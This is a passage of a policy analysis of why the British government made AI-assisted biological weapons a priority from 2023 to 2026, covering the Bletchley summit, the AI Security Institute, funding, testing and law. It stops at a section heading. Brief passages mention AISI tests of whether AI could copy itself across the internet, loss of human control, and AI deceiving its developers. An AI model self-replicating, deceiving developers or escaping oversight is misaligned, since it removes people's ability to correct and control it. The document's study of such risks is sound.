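# Why the UK made AI-enabled biological weapons a priority with a smaller biodefence establishment than the US

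## The question and the government bodies involved

Since 2023 the British government has treated the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons as one of the main dangers of the most advanced AI models. The subject was on the agenda of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That month the government also founded a public institute to test AI models, with biology and chemistry among the first subjects it planned to test. The United States has also taken up this danger, but it already had a large network of biodefence agencies, programmes and budgets. Biodefence is government work to prevent, detect and respond to biological attacks, though its budgets often also cover work against natural disease. Britain's biodefence establishment is small compared with the American one, and its laboratories and agencies belong to several different departments.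 Why did the British government give this risk such high priority?

The answer bears on how governments choose which AI risks to act on. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that set up the institute, lists disinformation, cyberattacks, help with chemical weapons, biased advice from chatbots and loss of human control over advanced systems, and acknowledges that some of the risks are contentious. No government can hire staff and write tests for all of these at once. The readiness thesis is the claim that governments take up the AI risks their institutions can already understand and act on. American policy looks easy to explain this way, but British policy looks like a hard case. If the thesis fails in Britain, a determined prime minister or a well-connected group of experts may be able to put a risk on the agenda with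 no established agency behind it. The answer would therefore affect how people try to get a government to act on a less familiar danger.

A small biodefence establishment may still be ready. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports progress on the government's 2023 strategy. In its foreword, Darren Jones, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, wrote that biological risks regularly top the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of the gravest emergencies the country could face. Ministers who had lived through Covid-19 did not need AI to make them aware of these risks.

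### Frontier AI and uplift

Frontier AI is the UK government's term, in use since 2023, for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models that qualified in 2023 no longer did by 2026. Most frontier models are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and which the public uses through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chemical and biological misuse means the deliberate use of AI to help make or use chemical or biological weapons. A model can be misused this way without being trained in weapons science, because some of the biology and chemistry that makes it useful to students and drug companies could also be used by someone with bad intentions.

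The most obvious way a chatbot can help is by gathering scattered published material and explaining it at whatever level the reader needs. Help with troubleshooting may matter more, because laboratory work often fails for reasons that textbooks do not cover, and a beginner with no experienced colleague to ask may give up. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions could replace some of the advice a colleague would give. Help with design comes mainly from specialised biological models, which learn from data such as genetic and protein sequences rather than from ordinary writing. They predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. These models are not general-purpose, so strictly they fall outside frontier AI, but British biosecurity policy covers both.

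Governments want to use the same tools for peaceful purposes. According to the UK government, its public health agency uses AI to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict the risk that strains of bird flu will jump to people, and a team at the University of Cambridge has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI.

Whether any of this makes an attack more likely depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other sources such as the internet. Suppose 10 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory exercise using only the internet, and 15 of another 100 complete it using the internet and a chatbot. The uplift is five percentage points, a 50% increase in successes, and how alarming that is depends on the exercise. A model can answer hard questions correctly and still give no uplift if a search engine would have worked as well, or if the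 person mainly lacks materials, equipment or practical skill.

The government has not always used such a strict measure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology came close to it in 2023, when it planned to test whether models could "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". In July 2026 the UK government went further and wrote that recent advances were giving people cheaper access to the skills and knowledge for high-risk research. That judgement covered gene sequencing, DNA synthesis and robotic laboratories as well as AI, so it does not show how much a chatbot adds.

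### Who answers to whom

No 10 is the Prime Minister's office at 10 Downing Street. The Cabinet Office supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet and coordinates the other departments. It leads on the 2023 Biological Security Strategy and convenes the departments involved. It is also in charge of national exercises, response plans and the Biothreats Radar, a tool that gives 14 departments and agencies live data on outbreaks.

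Other departments oversee the laboratories. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which answers to the Department of Health and Social Care, leads on infectious disease surveillance and diagnostic tests. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) answers to the Ministry of Defence and does its chemical and biological work at Porton Down in Wiltshire. It also leads a consortium on microbial forensics, the science of working out where a dangerous organism came from and whether someone engineered it.

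AI was the responsibility of a separate department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak created in 2023 with its own secretary of state. The same year his government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, to build technical expertise on the most advanced models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI tests models, researches how to make them safer and passes what it learns to ministers and other governments. It is not a regulator, and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release.

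AISI formally answered to the science and technology secretary, but it also had a direct route to No 10. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, until she stepped back from both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to the Prime Minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

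The division between AI and biodefence also appears in the July 2026 progress report, in which the UK government split its biosecurity work into 15 outcomes and gave each a lead. The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a unit that several departments share, led the outcome on keeping biological weapons out of the hands of states and terrorists. AISI's published research on AI and biology, and the plans for possible legislation on AI-enabled biological capabilities, came under a different outcome, on responsible innovation, which DSIT led. The arms-control side did some AI work, presenting a paper on AI risks to the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. But a technology department ran most of the public work on AI and biology, which is some evidence that the biodefence establishment had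 not claimed the subject.

Andy Burnham reassigned these responsibilities in his first days as Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, set out how DSIT's functions would pass to other departments, with AISI and AI strategy going to the Cabinet Office. It named no new lead for the responsible innovation outcome. A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet took in No 10 and an AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). This taskforce is unrelated to the one of 2023 and is responsible for overall AI strategy, including growth and the use of AI in public services. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet and divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the new business department.

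Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that the prime minister had scattered technology policy across Whitehall. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the former government AI adviser Matt Clifford called the end of DSIT a big mistake. For biological misuse, however, the changes may have brought policy closer together, because the people who test AI models and the people who coordinate biological security used to answer to different ministers and now sit in the same department.

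### The governments since 2022

Five prime ministers from two parties have held office since the start of 2022. The government's website labels older documents with the administration that issued them. The July 2026 progress report carries the label of Keir Starmer's government because it came out on 14 July, six days before he left office.

| Prime minister | Party | In office | Home of frontier AI safety work |
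|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson | Conservative | July 2019 to 6 September 2022 | No dedicated body |
| Liz Truss | Conservative | 6 September to 25 October 2022 | No dedicated body |
| Rishi Sunak | Conservative | 25 October 2022 to 5 July 2024 | DSIT, from 2023 |
| Keir Starmer | Labour | 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026 | DSIT |
| Andy Burnham | Labour | From 20 July 2026 | Cabinet Office |

Starmer resigned as Labour leader in June 2026, according to WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026), and Burnham replaced him without a general election. The next election need not take place until 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026). Burnham did not come to office with Sunak's interest in AI. It had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him in July, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The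 Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, but by the start of December he had promised to take personal charge of it.

### Prominence and follow-through

How much a government says about a risk may not match how much it does about it. Prominence is how high a risk ranks in what a government says. Follow-through is the staff, money, testing and law that a stated priority leads to.

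In AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named four areas for the institute's early tests. The first was dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. These included biological and chemical science, which had a prominent place but shared it with cybercrime, persuasion and disinformation.

The clearest evidence of follow-through is funding. On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Of this, £100 million will pay for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a larger figure of up to £300 million, but up to £200 million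 of that is computing credits, access to models and technical support from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will start with earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments, which would be as useful against a natural epidemic as against a weapon. This is strong follow-through on biosecurity, but weaker follow-through on the narrower aim of stopping people from misusing AI models. There was less progress on law, as in July 2026 the UK government had committed only to scoping options for legislation.

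Five weeks after the announcement, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that humans must keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, covers a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AI systems that might improve themselves, but does not mention biological weapons. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven examples of its research areas on its website. Neither chemistry nor biology was among them, although the government was about to promise a second AISI report that would assess frontier models in biology. Leaving a topic out of a speech or web page is therefore poor evidence that work on it has stopped.

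### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why the UK made AI-enabled biological weapons a priority. They overlap in places, since Porton Down is an institution and prime ministers listen to advisers, but they differ on which cause came first.

- Britain already had a biological security strategy, public health laboratories and officials who understood biological attack, so the government could take up the AI version of the danger with little new learning.
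- Rishi Sunak and his staff in Downing Street made the safety of frontier AI a personal cause in 2023, and biological misuse rose with it.
- Advisers, think tanks and AI companies that were already worried about biological misuse carried the idea into a government that was looking for expertise.
- Dstl's scientists at Porton Down had the sensitive weapons knowledge that serious testing requires, which made this a risk the state could examine for itself.

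## What the UK said and did about chemical and biological misuse, 2023 to 2026

### The Bletchley Park summit

The UK government published the summit's aims on 4 September 2023, eight weeks before it took place, and said the talks would focus on the dangerous capabilities of the most powerful AI systems. The only example it gave was that AI could spread information that undermines biosecurity. It did not mention cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

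By the end of October 2023 the summit's scope was wider. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, covered two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, or to interfere with critical systems. The other was loss of control, which could arise if advanced systems did not follow human values and intentions. The scope also included a few "narrow" systems, designed for a particular task, if their capabilities were dangerous enough. These could have included specialised biological models, although the introduction did not mention them.

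Misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation stayed off the summit's main agenda. Officials argued that the OECD, the Council of Europe and other international bodies were already working on these problems, and that Britain was dealing with them through its plans for AI regulation. The summit's focus on frontier AI also narrowed the agenda. Biased software can harm a job applicant without being especially advanced, whereas expert help with a weapon seems to need a highly capable model. Biology, hacking and loss of control were the obvious topics once the government had decided to focus on what only the newest models might make possible.

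About 150 people attended the summit, and on the first day they divided into eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) briefly summarises each one. François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse. Its participants concluded that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. They expected the danger to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain.

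This was a modest claim with little published support. The summary describes a discussion among ministers, companies and researchers, and refers to no experiment. It mentions hacking and weapons design in the same sentence, so readers cannot tell whether the participants thought AI helped equally with both. The government published the summaries as chair of the summit and stated that they were not UK policy. The case for urgent action on biological misuse in 2023 therefore depended mostly on a forecast about later models.

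Even so, the case for treating misuse as a present danger was stronger than the case for loss of control. Participants in the loss of control roundtable judged that existing systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk, but they could not rule out such a risk from future systems. The most alarmed language about existing AI came from the roundtable on its effects on society, which covered elections, crime and inequality. Participants there described the known risks as an existential threat to democracy and human rights. Only the misuse summary mentions biological or chemical weapons.

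The countries at the summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the same day. In it they committed to building a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants regarded misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing but disagreed about which risks should come first. On the second day a smaller group of countries and AI companies agreed that governments should test new models before release. Several participants wanted to eventually put the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

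### The institute's remit and its new name

The government launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit with a broad remit, which officials described in the chair's summary as all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to loss of control. The institute's founding paper was more specific about testing. It listed four areas, the first of which included biology and chemistry.

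In February 2025 the Labour government narrowed that remit. Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave examples of the serious risks the institute would study, starting with chemical and biological weapons, followed by cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with Dstl to assess frontier AI. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

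Critics said the government had reduced safety to security. In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute was no longer watching for harms to society and no longer seemed focused on AI that runs out of control. He noted that it had previously invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on biased AI in transport and emergency services. He also saw the change as part of an effort to align with the new Trump administration, since Britain and the United States had both just declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that harms the government had promised to tackle might now go unaddressed.

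Kyle answered ten days later in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He maintained that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. Other parts of his department dealt with bias, he wrote, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding programme, and work on AI assurance, which checks that AI systems are reliable and fair. He also warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had already insisted that it had focused on security from the start.

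The record supports parts of both accounts. The AI Security Institute's later work does not support Meyer's claim about loss of control. *Our Research Agenda*, an undated document that was on the institute's website in mid-2026, describes about 50 tests of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, and lists research on manipulation and on how society copes with widespread AI. Meyer's account holds up better on bias, which the government openly removed from the institute's remit. Kyle's claim of unbroken priorities is hard to reconcile with the government's November 2023 description of that remit, which included bias and misinformation.

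Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, raised a concern that matters more for biological misuse, that superficial checks done in the name of security could get AI systems approved before they were ready. She argued that evaluators must be insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release that renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute also announced a government agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. Kyle presented close work with companies as a strength because it allowed the government to test their models at all.

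The renaming kept the work on chemical and biological weapons and removed some of the other subjects competing with it for staff and attention. It may also have made the work easier to defend in Washington and Munich, where the government wanted to talk about security.

### Biological risk under Burnham

The July 2026 progress report was the last major biosecurity document of Starmer's government. In its foreword, Darren Jones wrote that the government would particularly focus on speeding up its defences against AI-assisted biological threats. By autumn, under Andy Burnham, public debate about AI had moved towards hacking and loss of control.

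On 12 October ministers announced their first package of measures on AI risk. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they promised to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, after pilots had identified more than 1,000. They also promised plans for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. None of the headline measures concerned biology.

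Twelve days later, the government returned to the subject with a large sum of money. It announced its National AI Biosecurity Initiative as part of a wider budget package, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of staying ahead of threats "from cyberattacks to biological risks", according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI had exposed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web.

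By the end of November Burnham was speaking mainly about human control of AI. He told MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, quoting a letter that de Zoete and Burnikell had sent him from the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he also told them Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI when Britain led the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street, one of his four principles for that agreement was to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors, which would cover biological misuse without naming it.

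### Was biological misuse at the centre?

The table shows where the government placed chemical and biological misuse on each occasion, and what it named alongside.

| Date | Occasion | Place of chemical and biological misuse | Named alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Aims of the summit | The only example of a dangerous capability | Nothing |
| October 2023 | Scope of the summit | A leading example of misuse, one of two risk areas | Cyberattacks; loss of control |
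| November 2023 | Summit roundtables | Part of one roundtable out of eight | Cyberattacks in the same session; loss of control and social harms in others |
| November 2023 | AISI's founding paper | Part of the first of four areas for testing | Cybercrime, persuasion, disinformation |
| February 2025 | Renaming of AISI | First example of a serious risk | Cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| Mid-2026 | AISI's research agenda | Second of six risk domains, as "dual-use science" | Cyber misuse first; four others after it |
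| 12 October 2026 | Measures on AI risk | No headline measure | Cyber defence, autonomous agents |
| 24 October 2026 | Budget package | £165 million | £130 million for cyber defence; £120 million for AISI |

Biological misuse was one of the UK government's three main AI risks, with cyberattacks and loss of control. The government focused mainly on it only in September 2023, when it had published about a page on the summit and needed an example. From October onwards, it almost always mentioned cyberattacks alongside biological misuse.

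It is still fair to call chemical and biological misuse a priority, because ministers from both main parties named it first or second among AI risks for three years. The order of a list is weak evidence of which risk mattered most, though, since a press officer may have put chemical and biological weapons first because they sound the most frightening.

In 2026 ministers' speeches moved towards the other two risks, largely because of events. Ministers could point to hacked systems and websites going offline. On biology, the Cabinet Office wrote in October about what may happen, saying that increasingly capable AI could lower barriers to harmful activity. Biosecurity still got more money than cyber defence in the October package.

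Explaining why Britain made biological weapons a priority therefore also means explaining why the other two risks were on the list. An explanation that works only for biology, such as the expertise at Porton Down, can't do that. Sunak's interest in frontier AI could explain all three risks, but not why biology was the first example used in September 2023.

### Staff

AISI's figure of more than 100 technical staff covers every subject it works on. In its research agenda, the institute mentions hiring specialists in biology, cybersecurity and the social sciences, but gives no breakdown by field.

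In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's website listed an interim director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a chair who invests in technology companies. Its chief technology officer had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had worked between them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute described its advisory board as made up of leaders in national security and machine learning. None of these descriptions mentioned biodefence. The government built the institute around people who understood AI, and brought in knowledge of biological weapons through specialist hires and partners.

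In the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), ministers reported that they had appointed a lead minister for biosecurity and set up an expert coordination unit in the Cabinet Office. DSIT had also created the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, whose members come from industry, universities and think tanks and meet every quarter. One of the panel's priorities was the combination of engineering biology, which means designing or altering living things for practical use, with technologies such as AI and laboratory automation. The panel advises and does not test models, but it gave officials a regular place to discuss the subject outside AISI.

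### Money

AISI's budget of £66 million a year covers all its areas of work, as do the grants of more than £15 million it distributes to outside researchers, so nobody outside government can tell how much goes to chemistry and biology. The October 2026 package added £120 million, nearly twice the institute's annual budget, but the yearly increase would be smaller if the money is spread over several years.

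AISI's budget is generous by international standards. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much. Britain therefore spends more than the United States on a dedicated public body for testing AI models, though this comparison leaves out the much larger American spending on biodefence, some of which may also pay for work on AI.

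Money specifically for AI and biosecurity came later. In its July 2026 progress report, the government mentioned £115 million for defences against AI threats, covering both the use of AI to improve biological security and protection against autonomous agents. The report does not divide the sum between them. A separate £2 million competition invited companies and universities to propose new ways to detect biological threats and develop treatments and protective equipment. The £165 million followed in October 2026. It is unclear whether this includes any of the £115 million, so adding the two could overstate the total.

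Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* describes the rest of the package, which included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents for defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In Bloomberg's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) saw a pattern in these announcements of the government setting up new institutions outside its departments to handle different aspects of AI. The AI Biosecurity Lab fits that pattern, as an independent non-profit that the Cabinet Office compares to AISI.

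The lab depends heavily on companies. It will get credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, and will have research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that develops AI for biology. Khlaaf's warning about independence applies less directly here, since the lab's first job is to use AI against disease, not to judge whether the companies' products are safe. But the lab may still find it awkward to publish evidence that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models help attackers while it relies on free credits from both.

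### Testing

The government's main work on misuse itself was testing. By July 2025 it reported that it had established a standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, so the institute does not have to assemble a new testing arrangement for each model. It had also worked with companies on their own thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company commits to adding safeguards or holding a model back.

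Outsiders know much less about AISI's work on chemical and biological misuse than about its work on hacking. In its research agenda, AISI describes more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills, sessions in which experts push a model to the limit of its abilities, and plans to measure how much AI models help unskilled people with cyber tasks. For dual-use science, it gives only a one-sentence definition and a note that it will not provide details.

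The biological tests are kept secret for a good reason, since publishing the questions that worry weapons experts would help the people those experts are worried about. Hacking tests are less sensitive. But the secrecy also means that neither Parliament nor independent scientists can check whether the biological tests are any good. The main public evidence is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The government counted the report among its achievements under the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, and a second edition is due by July 2027.

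The tests also depend on the companies' consent. In 2023 the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, and in November 2026 Burnham was still asking them to be transparent and offering AISI's help with evaluation. The Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in The House magazine, Taylor (2026) wrote that the institute was on a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. An institute that relies on goodwill for access has reason to be careful about what it publishes, and a legal right to test models would change that relationship.

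### Law

The Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 make it a crime to develop or produce these weapons, with or without the help of AI. No British law requires companies to prevent their products or services from being used for this purpose, and the most developed proposal for a law that would do so concerns DNA rather than AI.

Specialist companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Screening means checking whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. DSIT, on the advice of its Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers.

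Screening is useful against AI misuse because it works whichever model the customer has used for advice, whereas a chatbot's safeguards apply only to that chatbot. One of the Bletchley roundtables noted that a developer cannot withdraw an openly released model, and a determined user may be able to remove its safeguards. But under a voluntary scheme, a customer with bad intentions can look for a supplier who does not take part.

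In July 2025 the government wrote that it would put the guidance into law if necessary. Over the following year it surveyed suppliers and users on how many had adopted the guidance, and held technical talks with the EU on screening. In its July 2026 progress report it gave no survey figures and promised to decide within twelve months whether to make the guidance law.

Legislation on AI-enabled biology is further behind. The government's promise to "scope options to legislate" applied to the recommendations of the Biological Security Strategy in general, including ways to reduce the risks of AI-enabled biological capabilities. It gave no date beyond "as soon as parliamentary time allows". In the same report the government promised a draft bill on responding to pandemics, so it could plan biosecurity legislation when it considered the need clear.

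The government has moved faster on AI harms that people already experience. In early 2025 it said it would ban possession of AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, took credit for a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. These offences have identifiable victims, and police forces want the powers. A law on biological misuse would have to regulate scientific tools with many legitimate users in order to prevent an attack that may never happen. Officials have repeatedly insisted that any such measures be proportionate.

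In the same speech, on 12 October 2026, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers had in mind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they were considering strengthening to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. They also wanted to look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. A reporting duty could in principle cover a model that gave someone dangerous help with biology, but the measures were designed for computer networks and autonomous agents.

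## The view that ready institutions decide, and how UK and US biodefence compare

By the time ministers began to worry about chatbots, Britain had belonged to the treaty banning biological weapons for almost fifty years and had published its first biological security strategy, in 2018. According to the readiness thesis, this history explains why chemical and biological misuse could rise so quickly up the government's list of AI risks. The thesis is a reconstruction, since several authors have argued for parts of it but none appears to have argued for all of it under that name.

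### The argument step by step

The argument starts with the institutions that governments already had for dealing with biological weapons. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, US presidents of both parties funded large programmes against biological attack. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) lists ten federal departments and agencies that work on health security, which also covers epidemics and nuclear terrorism. According to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a study of how medicines became part of security policy, officials came to call vaccines and drugs "medical countermeasures", and the US government set up new institutions to develop them.

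British officials already grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. In 2021 the Integrated Review, the government's overall statement of security and foreign policy, judged it likely that a terrorist group would carry out a successful CBRN attack by 2030. Anyone who warned ministers about AI therefore had to convince them only that a model might help to make such a weapon, not that somebody might want one.

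Treaties gave officials a regular occasion to consider how new technology affects existing bans. The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons assesses whether advances in chemistry affect the chemical weapons treaty. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released AI models, recommends the board as a template for AI governance. Britain has argued for giving the biological weapons treaty a scientific advisory mechanism too.

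On this view, officials also find a risk easier to understand when it resembles one they know. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a paper about companies, that a firm's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects. A company's own research therefore gives it both new products and staff who can tell which outside discoveries matter. Similarly, a government department that employs microbiologists can judge a claim about AI and viruses for itself, while one without them has to rely on someone else's judgement. The analogy is limited, because departments do not compete for profit and ministers can order them to learn a new subject.

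Familiar categories also help settle who is responsible. The American political scientist John Kingdon pointed out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that people see a problem differently depending on how they categorise it. His example was transport for disabled people, which can be treated as a transport problem or a civil rights problem. AI help with a pathogen is easily recognised as a weapons problem, so it has an obvious place in government, unlike an AI system that deceives its developers.

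*Beyond the Binary* proposes that governments pair AI safety institutes with national security agencies, so that classified data and operational experience shape the tests. This could work well for biological weapons, on which those agencies have collected information for decades, but it offers much less for dangers they have never studied. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, includes a fictional case in which a company's model can help people develop new biological weapons and national security officials have already had several briefings on CBRN threats from AI. The case shows how easily its writers could imagine government officials who would listen to warnings about this danger.

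The last step, from understanding a risk to making it a priority, is the weakest. Kingdon thought three things develop largely independently: the problems people in government notice, the proposals specialists work on, and political events such as elections. A subject becomes ready for a decision when somebody connects all three during a short opportunity, which he called a policy window. Biological misuse had an advantage because specialists already had proposals they could adapt. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, applied the idea to frontier AI. Policy organisations saw a window opening after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but two years later Leicht thought it had been too small for their ambitions. Paying a public institute to test whether models could help with weapons was a modest request compared with regulating the whole industry, which may be why it succeeded.

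But other parts of Kingdon's work count against this step. He interviewed people working on health and transport policy in and around the US government, and concluded that elected politicians and their appointees had most influence over which subjects received attention. Career officials and outside specialists had more influence over the choice of options, and officials mattered most in carrying a policy out. If Whitehall works the same way, Britain's biodefence institutions could have shaped what the government did about AI and biological weapons without being the reason the prime minister was talking about them.

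Having institutions ready to deal with a risk can also keep it off the agenda. When the government planned the Bletchley summit, it left out bias and misinformation partly because other bodies were already working on them. In the hypothetical case in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, the company's leaders argue similarly that existing defences, such as checks on people who try to buy dangerous materials, should be enough whatever a model can teach. An official in a well-funded biodefence agency could easily agree, and treat AI as one more reason to continue existing programmes.

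The thesis also risks circular reasoning. Britain has regulators for elections, data protection and equality as well as laboratories that study pathogens, so it is usually possible to find a ready institution for any risk the government chose. To explain the choice, the thesis must measure readiness by what Britain had in 2023, independently of what the government did next.

### How much readiness is enough?

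The thesis has three versions, which make different predictions about Britain.

In the large-bureaucracy version of this view, a government needs big biodefence agencies before it will take up the threat of AI-enabled biological weapons. Careers and budgets in these agencies depend on the threat, and the agencies have the staff to lobby for attention. If so, Britain should have taken up the subject later than the United States and given it less prominence, or relied on American expertise. This version is wrong if Britain acted early and independently with a much smaller establishment.

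In the small-core version, a modest number of specialists is enough, provided they have security clearances and ministers listen to them, because understanding a threat takes about as much work for a small country as for a large one. A country with five times as many people needs about five times as many doses of a vaccine, but not five times as many assessments of what a toxin does. This version predicts that British weapons specialists were involved in the AI work from early on, as Dstl may have been, and that risks without such a core would rank lower. Loss of control is hard to explain this way, because Britain had no established agency for that danger in 2023 and still made it one of the summit's two risk areas.

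The follow-through version claims only that ready institutions decide how much staff, money and testing a risk gets once it has become prominent, whether through a prime minister's enthusiasm, a frightening demonstration or anything else. British speeches could therefore cover many risks while most of the money went to those that existing institutions knew how to handle. Even within biology, spending would favour work that public laboratories already do, such as detecting outbreaks, over the newer problem of controlling what a chatbot tells people. Heavy spending on a danger that no existing institution was ready to handle would count against this version.

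### What Britain had

The government published its Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, five months before the summit. It used "biological security" to mean protecting the country from biological risks of every origin, including natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, whether they affect people, animals, plants or the environment. The strategy therefore covers much more than defence against weapons. It includes foot and mouth disease, which cost the public sector £3 billion and private businesses a further £5 billion in 2001, and drug-resistant infections, which kill about 7,600 people a year in the UK.

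Covid-19 was the main reason for the new strategy. By then the government had spent £321 billion on measures against the pandemic. British scientists had learned to read the genetic code of viruses on a very large scale, and by February 2022 the UK had supplied a quarter of all the coronavirus genomes shared through the main international database. Britain was therefore readier to track a new disease than it had been in 2019, but that is weak evidence that it was ready to judge whether a chatbot could help a terrorist.

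In the strategy's short passage on deliberate misuse, ministers blamed the risk on the spread of information online and the growing number of researchers who could carry out risky experiments. They did not mention AI there, but elsewhere they described it as a source of new medicines and a skill the country might be short of. They noted that drug companies built around AI had 18 products in clinical trials, a figure from a report co-written by Ian Hogarth, later the chair of AISI.

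Three months later, biosecurity was the only example of a dangerous AI capability that the government gave in its aims for the summit. Biological security officials may have discussed the connection in classified papers, and the government acknowledged in 2026 that it cannot disclose some of the work under the strategy. But the published strategy gives little sign that biodefence officials were the ones pressing for action on AI.

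#### The £1.5 billion

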